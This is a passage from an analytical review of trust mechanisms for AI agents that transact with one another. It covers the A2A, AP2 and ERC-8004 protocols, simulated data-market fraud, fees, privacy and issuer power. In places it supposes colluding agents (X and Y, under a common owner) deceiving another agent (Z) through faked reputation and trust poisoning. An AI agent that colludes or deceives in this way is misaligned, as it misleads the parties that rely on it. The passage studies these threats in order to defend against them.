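Hu and Rong compare six grounds for trusting an agent: a third party's credential (which they call a "brief"), the agent's own claim, a cryptographic proof, a deposit or stake, reputation, and constraints on what the agent can do. They apply these to Google's A2A protocol, to ERC-8004 and to AP2, a protocol from Google, PayPal and others for agents that pay on people's behalf.

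| Basis of trust | A2A | AP2 | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Website certificates and access tokens | Signed "mandates" from the user | Optional |
| Claim | The agent's own card | Initially limited to approved participants | The agent's registration file |
| Proof | None required for the work | Signatures prove authorisation | Planned through the validation registry |
| Stake | None | Outside the protocol | Planned through the validation registry |
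| Reputation | None | Outside the protocol | Reputation registry |
| Constraint | Access controls | The agent doesn't handle sensitive payment details | Limits in blockchain programs |

An AP2 mandate records what the user authorised, such as a spending limit and the contents of a shopping cart. If Z's principal signed a mandate for $200, Z could prove it had permission to pay Y $200. The mandate wouldn't show that Y was a sensible choice, although the limit would cap the loss.

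Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, and they recommend four levels of protection depending on how much harm an action could do. An agent that only reads public information can rely on claims and credentials. Small, reversible payments need signed instructions and small refundable deposits. More serious actions need cryptographic proofs or several independent validators, as well as a deposit or insurance large enough to cover the worst loss. Life-critical decisions also need human approval and limits that nobody can override. At the two higher levels, reputation may help rank the candidates but can't replace the other checks.

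This advice is reasonable, but Hu and Rong base it on the protocols' designs and did not test them. They wrote before ERC-8004 went live and describe it as offering both proof and stake. Without a working validation registry, its users have mostly had claims and reputation, which Hu and Rong consider the easiest to manipulate. The constraints may matter most to Z, because a limit on what Y can access or spend protects Z even if Z wrongly believed X.

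### Switching the checks on and off

Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi (2026), in *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange*, simulated a market to test what identity checks and verification add to shared records of fraud. The market had 100 sellers of data, 30% of them fraudulent, and 200 buyers. Good data were worth 1 to a buyer, fraudulent data caused a loss of 2, and either kind cost 0.4. Buyers noticed the fraud in only 30% of fraudulent purchases.

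A third-party organisation could provide three services for a fee of 0.05 per trade. It could share records of detected fraud among all buyers and check sellers' identities to stop banned sellers from returning under new names. It could also verify data before each sale, which stopped 90% of fraudulent sales. Without identity checks, a banned seller had a 20% chance of returning in each round. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 300 rounds, across 30 runs.

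| Services | Buyer's payoff per round | Fraudulent purchases | Victims per active fraudulent seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.21 | 29.7% | 1.9 |
| All three | 0.54 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| All except identity checks | 0.48 | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| All except verification before sale | 0.51 | 1.4% | 3.0 |

With all three services, buyers earned almost the maximum of 0.55 after the fee. Without any of the services, buyers lost money on average, but 74% of them kept trading because they missed most of the fraud, so a high level of trading did not show that the market was honest.

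With verification but no identity checks, fewer purchases were fraudulent than with no verification, but buyers earned less because verification blocked many more attempted purchases, and a blocked buyer paid the fee and received nothing. If every banned seller returned at once, the buyer's payoff without identity checks fell to 0.30. With identity checks, banned sellers couldn't return, so the payoff stayed the same.

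The number of victims per fraudulent seller was highest without verification, even though fraud was rare. Buyers in the simulation chose at random among all sellers that weren't banned, so with fewer sellers left and more buyers taking part, each remaining seller had more customers, whether it was honest or not. Mano and colleagues instead attribute the result to buyers concentrating on the few fraudulent sellers that nobody had caught yet.

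These results are better evidence for identity checks than for verification. Mano and colleagues stress that certification can establish where data came from and that nobody has altered them, but not that they are correct. A seller that signs invented figures and delivers them unaltered would pass a check of origin and integrity, yet the simulated verification stopped 90% of all fraud. The simulation also has no run that removes only the shared records, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

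For trust poisoning, the simulation's most important omission is false accusations. Every fraud record in it was true, and identity checks prevented banned sellers from ever returning. In a real market with these rules, one successful false complaint could permanently exclude an honest seller. X and Y would also have no difficulty in such a market, since they are real agents with verified identities and genuine goods.

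### Fees and privacy

Even a cheap attestation can cost a lot compared with a typical x402 payment of one cent. At median fees, posting a single rating costs 27% of that payment on Base and five and a half times the payment on Ethereum. Enclave proofs are more expensive to check. A developer in the discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' standard reports that checking one on the blockchain can easily exceed the computation limit, and recommends checking them in batches off the blockchain.

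Batches would also make receipts affordable. A market could post one fingerprint that covers a thousand receipts, at a cost of less than a thousandth of a cent per receipt at Base's price for a rating. The cost of repeating the work is harder to reduce, because a full second run costs about as much as the first. If a validator instead repeats one job in 20 at random, the checks add only about 5% to the cost. But if a provider can save a cent by faking a one-cent job, it must then stand to lose a deposit of more than 20 cents on each job for cheating to be unprofitable.

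Tomašev and colleagues worry that if strong assurance is expensive, users with less money will have to rely on unchecked agents. They propose a minimum standard for everyone and compulsory checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions. They would also let short, low-risk tasks skip most of the process, since the checks could cost more than the task is worth.

Public receipts also reveal who hires whom, how often and at what price. A law firm's sudden need for translations from a particular language, for example, could itself be confidential. Chishti and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs can protect such information but require a lot of computation. Adding random noise to the data is another option, they add, but it weakens the verification.

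Privacy also protects colluders. Researchers found groups of linked wallets in x402 payments and ERC-8004 ratings because they could trace the money on public blockchains. If X and Y hid their payments, Z would lose its best chance of discovering their common owner. A credential could in principle prove that X and Y had different owners without naming the owners, but an issuer would first have to find out who owned each.

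### Dependence on issuers

Credentials therefore give a lot of power to the organisations that issue them. In SAGA, for example, a central provider enforces the rules for agents. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes SAGA as strong within one organisation's domain. Across an open network, however, SAGA depends on the kind of trusted party that such networks lack.

Mano and colleagues' second simulation shows what this dependence could cost sellers. Certification was voluntary, and sellers copied others that were earning more. Certified data sold for an extra 0.10, and sellers paid a fee of 0.05 per sale.

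| | No certification | Voluntary certification |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent purchases | 29.5% | 2.1% |
| Buyer's payoff | −0.29 | 0.39 |
| Profit of certified honest sellers | – | 0.99 |
| Profit of uncertified honest sellers | 0.40 | 0.03 |

About 68% of honest sellers became certified, and most of them did much better than before. The rest, mainly newcomers, sold almost nothing because buyers preferred certified data. When the fee rose to 0.2, just as many sellers stayed certified, although they now earned only 0.39, slightly less than honest sellers had earned without certification. They stayed because buyers had come to expect a certificate, so leaving would have earned them even less. Mano and colleagues therefore want rules to limit the fee, since competition between sellers won't do it.

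Certification also spread least where buyers needed it most. When 60% of sellers were fraudulent, only 23% of honest sellers joined, and 26% of purchases were still fraudulent. The simulation doesn't use data from a real market, and two of its three authors work for organisations with an interest in certification. Sugiyama's employer, the Data Society Alliance, has campaigned for the certifying organisation, and Mano's employer runs a data marketplace. The authors' finding that sellers could become trapped is more credible because it counts against their own proposal.

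Hu and Rong recommend having several issuers so that none becomes a choke point. Sellers could then leave an expensive issuer more easily. But buyers would have more issuers to evaluate, and if they accepted all of them equally, an attacker would only need a credential from the most careless one.
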